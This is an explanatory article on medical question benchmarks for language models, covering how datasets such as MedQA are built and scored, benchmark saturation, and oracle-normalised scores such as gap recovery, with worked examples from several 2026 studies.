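# Medical question benchmarks for large language models: how scores are made, normalised against an oracle, and read

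## How medical question benchmarks are built and scored

A medical question benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with known answers. Researchers give the questions to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) and calculate the percentage it answers correctly. This score is the most familiar evidence of a model's medical knowledge. Developers quote it when they release a model, researchers use it to rank models, and people cite it in debates about whether these systems are ready to help doctors and patients.

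Most of the questions come from exams that people take on the way to becoming doctors or specialists. There are thousands of these questions, each has an accepted answer, and a short program can mark them without a doctor. In their survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) call exam sets "low-cost unit tests of factual breadth". In software engineering, a unit test is a small automatic check.

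### One question, from source to score

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question:

> A 31-year-old woman has had palpitations, heat intolerance and weight loss for six weeks. Her eyes protrude slightly and her thyroid gland is smoothly enlarged. Her thyroxine level is high and her thyroid-stimulating hormone is undetectable. Which of the following is the most likely cause?
>
> (A) Iodine deficiency
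> (B) Antibodies that stimulate the thyroid
> (C) A viral infection of the thyroid
> (D) A tumour of the pituitary gland

The text down to the question mark is the stem, and the four lettered choices are the options. The benchmark's keyed answer is B, because the patient has Graves' disease. The stem, options and keyed answer make up one item.

To test a model, a program sends it a prompt containing the stem, the options and an instruction, such as to reason step by step and then give a single letter. There is no standard wording. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. They kept each benchmark's original prompt where one existed, otherwise used a common one, and wrote their own as a last resort. Other teams put a few worked examples before the question, which is called few-shot prompting.

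The model replies with text, and the program has to find the chosen letter in it. A reply to the thyroid question might end with "The answer is B", but it might also only name Graves' disease, or mention C and D in order to reject them. Warner and colleagues noticed in early runs that models were losing marks for correct answers in the wrong format. This happened most with small models and models fine-tuned (given extra training) on medical material, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for something short. Their marking function therefore accepts the letter, the full text of the option, or both. It searches for phrases such as "the answer is" and tries to skip letters that the model has ruled out. It can still mark a right answer wrong when it appears in the middle of a paragraph, and it also marks a reply wrong when it gives the wrong letter followed by the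 text of the right option.

An extreme case shows how much this step can matter. The leaderboard in *MedQA* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, lists Cohere's Command R+ at 2.65% on four-option questions, where picking letters at random would give about 25%. Vals AI reports that the model struggled to answer in the requested form and sometimes left out the letter, and that its staff wrote a script to catch other formats and checked the remainder by hand. Even so, a score that far below guessing can hardly reflect medical knowledge.

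Some teams compute the probability a model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable option as its answer, which avoids having to extract an answer from generated text. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) scored the main comparison in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* this way. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. In its basic form, it also doesn't let the model write out its reasoning before choosing, so the same model can score differently with this method than with extraction.

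The rest is arithmetic. The program compares the chosen letter with the key, records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and takes the mean over all N items:

accuracy = (number of items on which the model's answer matches the key) / N

The best-known test has 1,273 items, so each is worth about 0.08 of a percentage point, and a score of 96% means that roughly 1,222 answers match the key and 51 don't. A lucky guess counts as much as a sound diagnosis. All mistakes also count equally, however dangerous they are, so overlooking a heart attack lowers the score as much as misremembering an enzyme.

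Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs over the same items give slightly different totals. Many teams therefore run the whole test k times and report the mean accuracy, written avg@k. An avg@10 on 1,273 items uses 12,730 answers. Voting also has the model answer each question several times, but counts only its most frequent answer. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) used this method under the name self-consistency. If a model gets an item right in six attempts out of ten, that item contributes 0.6 of a mark under avg@10 and a full mark under a ten-way vote. Averaging gives a more stable estimate of single-answer accuracy, while voting changes the system being tested and often improves it.

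### The main question sets

Most of the argument is about MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled it from 61,097 questions for medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. In work on language models, "MedQA" nearly always means the 12,723 English questions, which follow the style of the multi-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE).

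According to the appendix to the MedQA paper, Jin and colleagues scraped these questions from three websites that offer question banks to students (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio), and the material mixes real exam questions with mock ones. Later papers, including one by Griot and colleagues, often attribute the questions to the examining board itself. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates, shuffled the options and, citing fair use, deleted one wrong option at random from each US question. This left four options, which makes the right answer slightly easier to guess than in the source. They then split the questions at random, with 80% for training systems, 10% for development and 10% (1,273 items) for the test. In a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a mechanism or something similar, and two asked for a bare fact.

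*MedMCQA* (2022) describes a much larger set of about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects and about 2,400 topics. Most are short recall questions that don't describe a patient. Its makers split the set by exam, whereas MedQA's makers split theirs by question. They also withheld the answers to the official test part so that these could not leak. As a result, a "MedMCQA score" can refer to the validation part, whose answers are public. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports its score on 4,183 questions, the size of the validation part.

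Each PubMedQA item pairs a question with the abstract of a research paper, without its conclusion, and the model has to answer yes, no or maybe. Because the abstract supplies the evidence, the benchmark tests reading more than recall. One item asks whether double balloon enteroscopy, a way of examining the small bowel, works and is safe in a community hospital. The abstract reports on 88 procedures in 66 patients, and the keyed answer is yes. Experts labelled 1,000 items, of which 500 serve as the test.

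The medical parts of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a general test with 57 subjects) come from questions that students gathered from public websites. Medical papers usually use six subjects: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine. Together they have 1,089 test questions, but some subjects are small. Medical genetics has only 100 questions, so each one is worth one percentage point of that subject's score.

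As scores on these sets climbed, researchers released harder ones. MedXpertQA has 2,460 text-only items from 17 specialties, with about ten options each. The models in *Medmarks* averaged about 24% on it, and Warner and colleagues called it largely unsolved in May 2026. That description is already out of date, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reaches about 71%. MedBullets has 308 questions in the style of the later USMLE steps. They come from the social media account of one of the question banks that also supplied MedQA. One version has four options per question, and the other uses the same stems but adds a fifth, wrong option.

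| Set | Where the questions come from | Items usually scored | Format | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | Question banks for the US licensing exam | 1,273 | 4 options, mostly patient cases | 25% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4,183 | 4 options, mostly recall | 25% |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | 500 | Yes, no or maybe | 33% |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | Public websites | 1,089 | 4 options | 25% |
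| MedXpertQA (text) | Difficult medical exam questions | 2,460 | About 10 options | About 10% |
| MedBullets | A question bank's social media posts | 308 | 4 or 5 options | 25% or 20% |

In a 2022 paper, Singhal and colleagues at Google turned this assortment into something like a standard by grouping seven question sets under the name MultiMedQA. Four were MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU. Two more, LiveQA and MedicationQA, consist of questions from the public that call for written answers. The team added the seventh, HealthSearchQA, which contains 3,375 health questions that people commonly type into a search engine. Their model Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, 57.6% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA, the best results on each at the time.

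Flan-PaLM did less well on long written answers. A panel of clinicians judged 61.9% of them to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. MultiMedQA therefore always covered more than exam accuracy, but exam accuracy is easier to recompute for every new model than clinicians' ratings are to collect. Griot and colleagues describe MultiMedQA as still the most commonly reported medical benchmark in 2025. Within it, MedQA became the usual measure, probably in part because a licensing exam has a pass mark that everyone understands.

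### What a percentage can be compared with

The lowest sensible reference for interpreting an accuracy score is the chance level, the expected score from random guessing, which is 1/m when each item has m options. A score of 40% is therefore fifteen points above chance on MedQA and about thirty points above it on MedXpertQA. The true floor can be slightly higher than 1/m because correct answers are seldom spread perfectly evenly over the letters. B is correct for 27.1% of MedQA's US development questions, so always answering B would score about two points higher than random guessing.

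MedQA became famous through comparison with the pass mark for the licensing examination, usually put at about 60% of questions correct. Singhal and colleagues (2023) credit Flan-PaLM as the first model to exceed this "commonly quoted passmark" on MedQA, and they list GPT-3.5 at 60.2%, roughly at the pass mark. The comparison is loose because the threshold belongs to an official examination with its own selection of questions, while MedQA is a random draw from scraped question banks, including mock questions, with one wrong option removed from each question. A score of 65% on MedQA therefore exceeds the commonly quoted pass mark but does not show that the model would pass the examination.

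A human baseline is the score that people get on the same items, and not every benchmark has one. Jin and colleagues gave none for MedQA because examinees differ too much, with the best students scoring close to full marks and the weakest failing. PubMedQA has a human baseline of 78.0%, which Flan-PaLM passed by one percentage point in 2022. Any such figure depends on who the people were, how much time they had and whether they could look things up, so a claim that a model is "above human level" is incomplete without those details.

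### From 37% to 96%

When MedQA appeared in 2020, the best system its makers built scored 36.7% on the US questions. It searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and passed them to a language model trained on biomedical papers. A plain search method, with no neural network to read the passages it found, scored within one percentage point of that system. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% in 2022.

In 2023 Med-PaLM's successor, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5%, a score that was widely quoted for a time. This was an upper figure, as the unified version of the model, tuned for all of MultiMedQA, scored 85.4%. The team also made a variant fine-tuned only on multiple-choice questions. Under a new prompting method called ensemble refinement, the model wrote 11 reasoned answers to a question, read them back, wrote 33 refined answers and submitted the most frequent one, for a total of 44 written answers per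 question. OpenAI's GPT-4-base scored 86.1% at about the same time.

By April 2026 the top three scores on Vals AI's leaderboard were 96.52% for o1, 96.38% for GPT 5.1 and 96.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Nine models scored between 96.0% and 96.6%, and on a test of 2,000 questions half a point is ten questions. The order had also become hard to accept as a ranking of medical knowledge. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, yet it ranked above several of the company's later models. GPT 5 Mini, a small and cheap model, scored 96.06%, while the newer and larger GPT 5.2 scored 94.13%.

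A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Vals AI has archived its MedQA test for this reason and no longer runs it on new models. Vals AI says almost all recent models score over 95%. That is slightly overstated, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 92.06% on the same leaderboard, but the decision to archive the test looks right. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, because some questions have a wrong answer key or can't be answered, so a model at 96% could already be near the limit.

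Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are being compared. *Medmarks* tested 61 models, many of them small, and their mean MedQA score was about 78%. On Vals AI's list, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 62.61%. MedQA is still useful for choosing among models of that size.

### What raw accuracy leaves open

Most published medical scores are raw accuracy, with no adjustment for chance or anything else. Warner and colleagues instead rank models by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over benchmarks with more weight for the larger ones. A model's win rate shifts whenever models join or leave the comparison. Other benchmarks, such as HealthBench, mark free-text answers against lists of criteria that physicians wrote. Ye and colleagues cite a systematic review that found the field relies heavily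 on accuracy and does little testing of safety or calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right).

A reader who sees a headline score of 96% first needs to know which questions were used. Vals AI describes a sample of 2,000 randomly selected MedQA questions, which is more than the 1,273 in the official test part, so some must come from the parts meant for training and development. It also made further versions of each question with racial stereotypes inserted. The top of the scale is open to dispute too, and some researchers prefer to measure a score against an oracle, a reference condition that had something the tested model lacked, such as the right evidence. The score also depends on the prompt, how the program read the answers, whether the result comes from one run, ten runs or a vote, and whether the questions were in the model's training data, which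 is possible because they have been public since 2020. The hardest thing to judge is what the score means for patients, because their problems don't come as a short written summary with four possible answers.

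## What an oracle is and how a score is normalised against one

An oracle is a reference condition that has something the tested system lacks. Researchers score it on the same items as the system and use its score as the upper mark of a scale. The lower mark, called the baseline, is usually the score from guessing or from a version of the system without the component under study. If the baseline is 50%, the oracle scores 80% and the system scores 60%, the system has covered a third of the distance from the baseline to the oracle.

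The term "oracle" comes from computability theory, where it means an imagined device that answers a hard question in a single step. Medical evaluation has no standard oracle. At least six references are called oracles or serve the same purpose, and a normalised score means little unless the reader knows which one the writer used.

### Six references

The simplest oracle is a perfect responder, which matches the answer key on every item and so scores 100%. Nobody has to build or run it. Describing a score of 96% as four points short of perfect compares it with this oracle.

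An evidence oracle is the tested model with the relevant evidence in its prompt. If a system searches medical papers before it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), the researcher runs the model again with only the passages that support the answer. Any remaining mistakes then come from reading or reasoning, not from the search. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) uses this idea in a protocol where the same model answers the same questions under four conditions: with no evidence, with a long text that contains the evidence among other material, with a few passages picked by a search program, and with only the annotated supporting passages. The model's settings and the marking rules stay fixed. Xia tested five models on general questions, not medical ones, but the design does not depend on the subject.

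A full-case oracle is also the tested model, but given the patient's complete record. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit, then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations or tests before it must name a diagnosis. In the static version, the same model receives everything it could have uncovered, including the images, in one prompt. All seven models did worse when they had to gather the facts themselves. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the whole difference to gathering evidence, but some of it may arise because one orderly prompt is easier to reason over than a long conversation.

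A perfect selector needs a pool of models, and it scores a point on an item whenever at least one model in the pool has the right answer. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, define it with a variable R_m, which is 1 if model m answers an item correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The selector's accuracy q is the average over items of the largest R_m. If the best single model has accuracy p, the most that selection can add is

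q − p = the share of items that the best single model gets wrong and some other model gets right

A real router, a program that decides which model should handle each question, has to choose before any model has answered, usually from the wording of the question, while the selector works from the marked answers. The best possible router that uses only the question therefore scores somewhere between p and q, possibly close to p. On a set of school science questions, the best of eight small models scored 87.3% and the selector 97.0%. The best router that Shihab and colleagues tested gained 1.4 of the 9.7 percentage points between them.

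The selector's score also depends on how many answers it can choose from, since another answer can raise the score but never lower it. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) uses a generous version in which a perfect judge picks from several answers by each of 21 models. With ten answers per model, the judge has up to 210 candidates for each question. One of the paper's 16 benchmarks is MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations.

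The remaining two references are other test-takers, one a stronger model that a researcher trains or chooses to show what good performance looks like, and the other a group of human experts. Learning Subwiki's *Normalized gain score* argues that the top of the scale should be the score that experts can reliably reach, and that when experts fall short of full marks, the top should be their mean score.

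### Ceilings, gold standards and human baselines

In medicine, a gold standard is the best available way of establishing whether a patient has a disease, such as examining a tissue sample. In a benchmark, it is whatever determines which answers count as correct. The gold standard in *Hx2Dx* is the treating doctors' final diagnosis, which laboratory evidence often confirmed. The full-case oracle is a model that predicts that diagnosis, and it is sometimes wrong. Only the perfect responder always matches the gold standard, because it copies the answer key, including any mistakes.

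A ceiling is a score that no system can exceed. The perfect responder's score is a ceiling for every system because 100% is the maximum. The perfect selector's score is a ceiling for any system that must return one of the pool's answers unchanged, but a system that combined several answers into a new one could score higher.

A model can score higher than its evidence oracle. Xia calls the oracle "not a guaranteed ceiling" because the annotated passages may leave out neighbouring sentences that help. In one of Xia's tests, a model scored 0.909 with the annotated passages and 0.981 with the passages the search program picked. Its score without evidence was zero, so its normalised score was 0.981 / 0.909, or 108%.

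Many researchers use the word more loosely. Ravenda and colleagues call the static version of a case a "natural upper bound", and *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) uses "ceiling accuracy" for a model's score when a simulated patient reveals the whole case. More information should usually raise the score, but it may not, because a long record also contains distracting findings. A stronger model's score is not a guaranteed limit either. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), models trained on a weaker model's labels beat their "strong ceiling", a model trained on correct labels, by a tiny margin of 0.11 points on average.

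The term "human baseline" is awkward here because "baseline" otherwise means the bottom of the scale, while a human score can fall anywhere on it. A human score becomes an oracle only when a researcher puts it at the top. If the oracle on PubMedQA is the human score of 78.0% and the baseline is guessing, Flan-PaLM's score of 79.0% is 102% of the way from baseline to oracle. Results above 100% are unremarkable when the oracle is a human score.

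### The formula

The oracle-normalised score R is

R = (S − S_base) / (S_oracle − S_base)

where S is the tested system's score, S_base the baseline's and S_oracle the oracle's. R is 0 for a system that does no better than the baseline and 1 for a system that matches the oracle. Multiplied by 100, it gives gap recovery as a percentage. R is negative if the system does worse than the baseline. The formula has no sensible reading unless the oracle beats the baseline, and it becomes unstable when the gap between them is small.

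Chance-corrected accuracy is a special case. Let the oracle be the perfect responder, so that S_oracle = 1, and let the baseline be random guessing among m options, so that S_base = 1/m. The formula becomes

R = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Flan-PaLM's 67.6% on the four-option MedQA questions then becomes (0.676 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 57%. This estimates the share of answers the model knows, assuming it guesses blindly among the m options on the rest. If it knows a share k, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m, and solving for k gives the same formula. Few test-takers guess blindly whenever they don't know the answer, because partial knowledge often lets them rule out an option or two.

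Rescaling all the scores in the same linear way leaves R unchanged. If every score S becomes aS + b, with a > 0, the b cancels in both subtractions. The numerator is then a(S − S_base) and the denominator a(S_oracle − S_base), so the a cancels too. R is therefore the same whether the scores are percentages or fractions. Correcting all three scores for chance before normalising them against an evidence oracle also leaves R unchanged, as long as they come from the same items.

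Other transformations do change R. If the baseline scores 50%, the system 70% and the oracle 90%, R is 0.50. Converting these scores to log-odds, a scale statisticians often use for proportions, lowers R to about 0.39. Changing the measure, for example from exact matches to partial credit, can also alter R.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of oracle. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports several possible baselines for a test of 3,842 questions. Random guessing scores 25.04%. A slightly better-informed baseline always picks the option that was most often correct in the training data, whatever the question. Another compares a language model's internal representations of the question and of each option, with no further training, and scores 33.97%. With a perfect responder as the oracle, a system that scores 60% on this test would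 have an R of 0.47 if the baseline is random guessing and 0.39 if it is the untrained comparison.

### Reasons for normalising

One reason to normalise scores is to compare tests on which the same percentage means different things. A score of 60% on true-or-false questions is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect, while 60% on four-option questions is almost halfway. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewrote exam questions in other forms, such as statements to accept or reject, so it corrected every score for chance. After this correction, Llama3-70B, an open-weight model, scored about 64% on the original MedQA questions, 42% on the rewritten ones, and 18% on a third task, in which it had to order examinations and diagnose patients from hospital records.

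The fall from 42% to 18% is harder to interpret than the one before it because the hospital task is both harder and marked more strictly. A correct diagnosis earns only partial credit if the model failed to order some of the relevant examinations. Chance correction removes only the advantage of guessing. Adjusting for difficulty requires an oracle that scores lower on harder items, as an evidence oracle usually does. A perfect responder can't provide this adjustment because it gets full marks on every item.

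Normalising also subtracts the score a model gets without evidence. Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with evidence, but 0.10 and 0.50 without it. Evidence added 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's. If the oracle score were 0.70 for both, the first would have recovered 83% of the gap between its score without evidence and the oracle score, and the second 50%. This matters for medical questions because models have often learned the relevant facts in training, so a search tool can look useful when it has contributed little.

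Neither a system's score nor its gain over its baseline shows how much it could still improve through better use of evidence. In Xia's other example, two systems both gain 0.30, but the right evidence could have added 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other. The first has recovered 75% of the available gain and the second 37.5%, so the second has far more room to improve.

The same comparison can show whether a low score comes from a weak component or an impossible task. On Xia's artificial test, the model Qwen3-14B scored 0.526 when the evidence was somewhere in a long text and 0.995 when it had only the supporting passages. The model could answer the questions, so its difficulty was in using evidence surrounded by other material. If the second score had also been near 0.5, improving the search would have been a waste of effort. On questions based on Wikipedia articles, the same model did better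 with the full text (0.689) than with three retrieved passages (0.558). The search program was the likely weakness there, because it can miss one of the facts needed to answer a question.

### From physics teaching to language models

Teachers used this calculation long before anyone applied it to language models. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, compared 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students in total. The students took a test of basic concepts before and after the course, and Hake calculated each class's normalised gain:

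g = (average score after − average score before) / (100 − average score before)

Normalised gain uses a class's own starting score as the baseline and a perfect score as the oracle. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, quote the usual description of it as "the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have learned". A class that rises from 40% to 60% and a class that rises from 70% to 80% both have a gain of one third.

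Hake preferred normalised gain to simpler measures because it had almost no correlation with starting scores (+0.02), which let him compare classes that had started from very different levels. Final scores had a correlation of +0.55 with starting scores, so a course could look good because its students already knew a lot. Raw gains had a correlation of −0.49, since students who begin near the top have little room to improve. The 14 traditional lecture courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses with more discussion and hands-on work averaged 0.48. Hake had asked teachers to send in their results, and he acknowledged that this favours courses with high gains, so the 0.48 may be too high.

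In a later post to a physics teachers' mailing list, Hake listed two earlier, independent inventions of the same measure, by Hovland and colleagues in 1949 and by Gery in 1972. Hovland's group used it to judge instructional films.

In 2023 a team at OpenAI put a model at the top of the scale instead of a perfect score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, and they studied a stand-in for the problem with a small model as the teacher. They first trained the small model on correct labels, and its score is the baseline. Then they trained a large model on the labels that the small one produced. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score is the oracle, which they called the strong ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025)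 writes out the resulting measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

This is the formula for R with its terms renamed. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, it recovered nearly 80%. Large models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

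Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from April 2026, still uses this measure. Two human researchers spent seven days improving methods of this kind and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic calls the researchers' result the human baseline, which here is far below the top of the scale.

### One raw score, four normalised scores

In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 four-option items, each based on a patient. For every item, a router chooses one of three models. The chosen model receives the patient's opening complaint, questions a simulated patient, searches a library of clinical guidelines and picks an option. The complete system answers 60 items correctly.

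A researcher could normalise that 60 in at least four ways. Each oracle below, except the perfect responder, replaces one part of the system with an ideal version, and the matching baseline removes that part.

| Oracle | Baseline | Baseline score | Oracle score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect responder | Random guessing | 25 | 100 | 35/75 = 47% |
| Evidence oracle: the right guideline passage replaces the search | No search | 50 | 80 | 10/30 = 33% |
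| Full-case oracle: the complete record replaces the interview | Opening complaint only | 30 | 70 | 30/40 = 75% |
| Perfect selector: a right answer from any of the three models counts | Best single model on every item | 55 | 80 | 5/25 = 20% |

All four percentages describe the same 60 correct answers. The interview works fairly well, while the router adds little to using the best model every time. The part with the lowest percentage isn't necessarily the one most worth fixing. The search has recovered 33% of its gap and the router 20%, but a perfect version of either would raise the system from 60 correct answers to 80.

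Those two gains can't be added together, because the right passage and a better choice of model might correct some of the same items. The selector's 80 must include all 60 items that the system got right, since each of those answers came from a model in the pool. Some of those 60 may be missing from the evidence oracle's 80, because a new passage can cause a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

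Changing only the baseline also changes the result. If the baseline is random guessing instead of the version without search, the system has covered 35 of the 55 points to the evidence oracle, or 64%. Some writers skip the baseline and divide the system's score by the oracle's, which gives 60/80, or 75%. By that measure, the version without search would already reach 63% of the oracle's performance. A bare claim that the system "achieves 75% of the oracle" could therefore refer to its interviewing or to this cruder ratio for its search, and a reader needs both reference scores to know which.

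## When an oracle-normalised score misleads

When the gap between baseline and oracle is only a point or two, small changes in any of the three scores can produce very large percentages.

One example is KMed-31B, a medical model that the South Korean company NAVER described in November 2026. NAVER first trained four specialist models from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Two answered exam questions (with and without answer options), one diagnosed published cases, and one handled consultations with patients and clinicians. NAVER then trained KMed-31B to reproduce the skills of all four.

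KMed-31B's gap recovery on six benchmarks measures how much of the specialists' improvement it kept. For each benchmark, the baseline was the original Gemma model's score, and the oracle was the highest score among the four specialists. The comparison was a mixed-training model, which was trained on all four kinds of task at once.

| Benchmark | Gemma (baseline) | Best specialist (oracle) | Gap | KMed-31B | KMed-31B gap recovery | Mixed-training gap recovery |
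|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 22.95 | 46.04 | 23.09 | 41.87 | 82% | 89% |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.92 | 59.62 | 21.70 | 50.20 | 57% | 94% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 53.86 | 56.63 | 2.77 | 56.32 | 89% | −118% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 75.89 | 76.91 | 1.02 | 76.06 | 17% | −136% |
| NEJM AI QA | 75.54 | 77.17 | 1.63 | 78.03 | 153% | 9% |
| MedQA | 93.08 | 94.34 | 1.26 | 94.38 | 103% | −6% |

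The two HealthBench tests use written answers, and the other four are multiple-choice. Three of the calculations are:

HealthBench Hard: (41.87 − 22.95) / (46.04 − 22.95) = 18.92 / 23.09 = 82%

JAMA Clinical Challenge: (76.06 − 75.89) / (76.91 − 75.89) = 0.17 / 1.02 = 17%

NEJM AI QA: (78.03 − 75.54) / (77.17 − 75.54) = 2.49 / 1.63 = 153%

All the extreme percentages come from the multiple-choice tests, where the gaps are between one and three points. KMed-31B's gain of 2.46 points on MedXpertQA counts as 89%, while its nearly equal gain of 2.49 points on NEJM AI QA counts as 153%. The mixed-training model's −136% on JAMA Clinical Challenge means it scored 1.39 points below the original Gemma.

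A half-point change in the oracle's score can change gap recovery a lot. If the best specialist had scored 76.41 on JAMA Clinical Challenge, KMed-31B's gap recovery would be 33%, and at 77.41 it would be 11%. The mixed-training model's gap recovery would be −267% and −91% respectively. On HealthBench Hard, moving the oracle's score by half a point either way would give KMed-31B a gap recovery of 84% or 80%.

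### A reference made from several models

No single specialist achieved all six oracle scores. The consultation specialist supplied both HealthBench scores, but training for consultations can lower exam scores. After its first stage of training, this specialist scored 5.61 points below the original Gemma on MedXpertQA and 3.16 points below it on JAMA Clinical Challenge. A model with 100% gap recovery on every test would therefore match a combination of scores that no specialist is known to have.

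A model can also score higher than the composite. KMed-31B did so on two tests, and when NAVER's developers applied the same method to another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the resulting model beat its specialists' best scores on all four multiple-choice tests.

Gap recovery also depends on the choice of baseline. The mixed-training model started from the consultation specialist's first-stage checkpoint, which was already weaker than the original Gemma on exam questions, and then regained 2.33 points on MedXpertQA and 1.77 on JAMA Clinical Challenge. With that checkpoint as the baseline, its gap recovery is 28% instead of −118% on MedXpertQA, and 42% instead of −136% on JAMA Clinical Challenge. The checkpoint baseline isolates the effect of the mixed training, while the original baseline shows whether the finished model is better than Gemma.

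### The best of several noisy scores

Using the highest of several measured scores as the oracle also tends to set the oracle too high, because chance is more likely to have raised the highest score than lowered it.

Suppose that four specialists all have a true accuracy of 76.4%, and that each measured score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 76.9% on average. If the original model's true accuracy is 75.9%, the gap between it and the best specialist will look like one point instead of half a point. A merged model exactly as good as the specialists will then appear to have recovered only about half the gap. NAVER's developers averaged ten runs of each multiple-choice test, which reduced this problem but couldn't eliminate it.

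The bias grows when a researcher picks the best model separately for every question. *The Capability Frontier* gives an approximation for L equally good models that each answer a question G times:

bias ≈ σ √(2 ln L / G)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the mark for a single answer. The bias grows with the number of models and halves when each model gives four times as many answers. With 21 models and ten answers from each, the uncorrected oracle overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

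When a researcher keeps only one answer per model, the result can depend heavily on which answer it is. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the oracle for one pair of models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% for this reason alone. Choosing the better model for each problem added an estimated 0.58 points, about a fifth of that range.

Such an oracle also sees the answers before choosing, as a perfect selector does. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that must commit to one model will be right 10% of the time, while an oracle that earns the point if any of the ten is right will succeed 65% of the time, provided their answers are independent. Better routing cannot close that gap, because all ten models are equally good choices.

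One remedy for the selection bias is to choose the oracle on one set of answers and score it on another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied an oracle that picks, for each science problem, how many answers a model should generate before taking a majority vote. When the oracle was chosen and scored on the same answers, it scored 14 points higher than a single answer for one model and 17 points higher for another. After cross-validation, which separates the two steps, and a further check, the paper estimated achievable gains of 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

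### When the oracle does not beat the baseline

A case is invalid if the oracle scores no higher than the baseline, because the formula then divides by zero or reverses the meaning of the result.

Xia's tests show how this happens. Xia sorted 200 questions based on Wikipedia articles into 38 groups and calculated a normalised score for each group. For the model Qwen3-14B, ten groups were invalid. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, its average score on them was 0.742 without evidence and 0.703 with the annotated supporting passages. With passages from a search program it scored 0.825. Applying the formula to these averages gives

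(0.825 − 0.742) / (0.703 − 0.742) = −213%

The search results helped, but the normalised score is strongly negative. With the full text, the model scored 0.729, slightly worse than with no evidence, and the formula gives +33%.

Xia excludes invalid groups and reports how many there were. This is the right practice, but it means the average covers only the groups where the annotated evidence helped, so Xia also gives the ordinary scores on all the questions.

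Some groups may be invalid only by chance, since 200 questions split into 38 groups gives about five per group. When Xia used 500 questions, Qwen3-14B had five invalid groups out of 46. Invalid groups are probably a greater problem on a saturated medical test, where a strong model can answer most questions without evidence.

### What clipping and averaging hide

Researchers sometimes clip normalised scores, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating an average, but readers can no longer tell from the scores whether a system did worse than its baseline or beat the supposed oracle.

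In one of Xia's tests, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 108% of the gap, which clipping reduces to 100%. For the main results, Xia clips each group separately before averaging and gets 98.1%, which looks like a small shortfall. Xia also publishes the unclipped ratio, which shows that the search results beat the oracle.

Clipping can also turn noise into an apparent gain. Suppose a useless search tool has a normalised score of +0.2 in half the groups and −0.2 in the other half, by chance. The average is zero, but after clipping it is 0.1.

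The method of averaging matters just as much. An average of ratios gives every test equal weight, however small its gap. A ratio of averages divides the mean gain by the mean gap, which is the same as weighting each test's ratio by the size of its gap. NAVER's six benchmarks give very different results under the two methods:

| Summary of the six benchmarks | KMed-31B | Mixed-training model |
|---|---|---|
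| Mean raw score | 66.14 | 65.93 |
| Average of the six gap recoveries | 83% | −11% |
| The same average after clipping | 74% | 32% |
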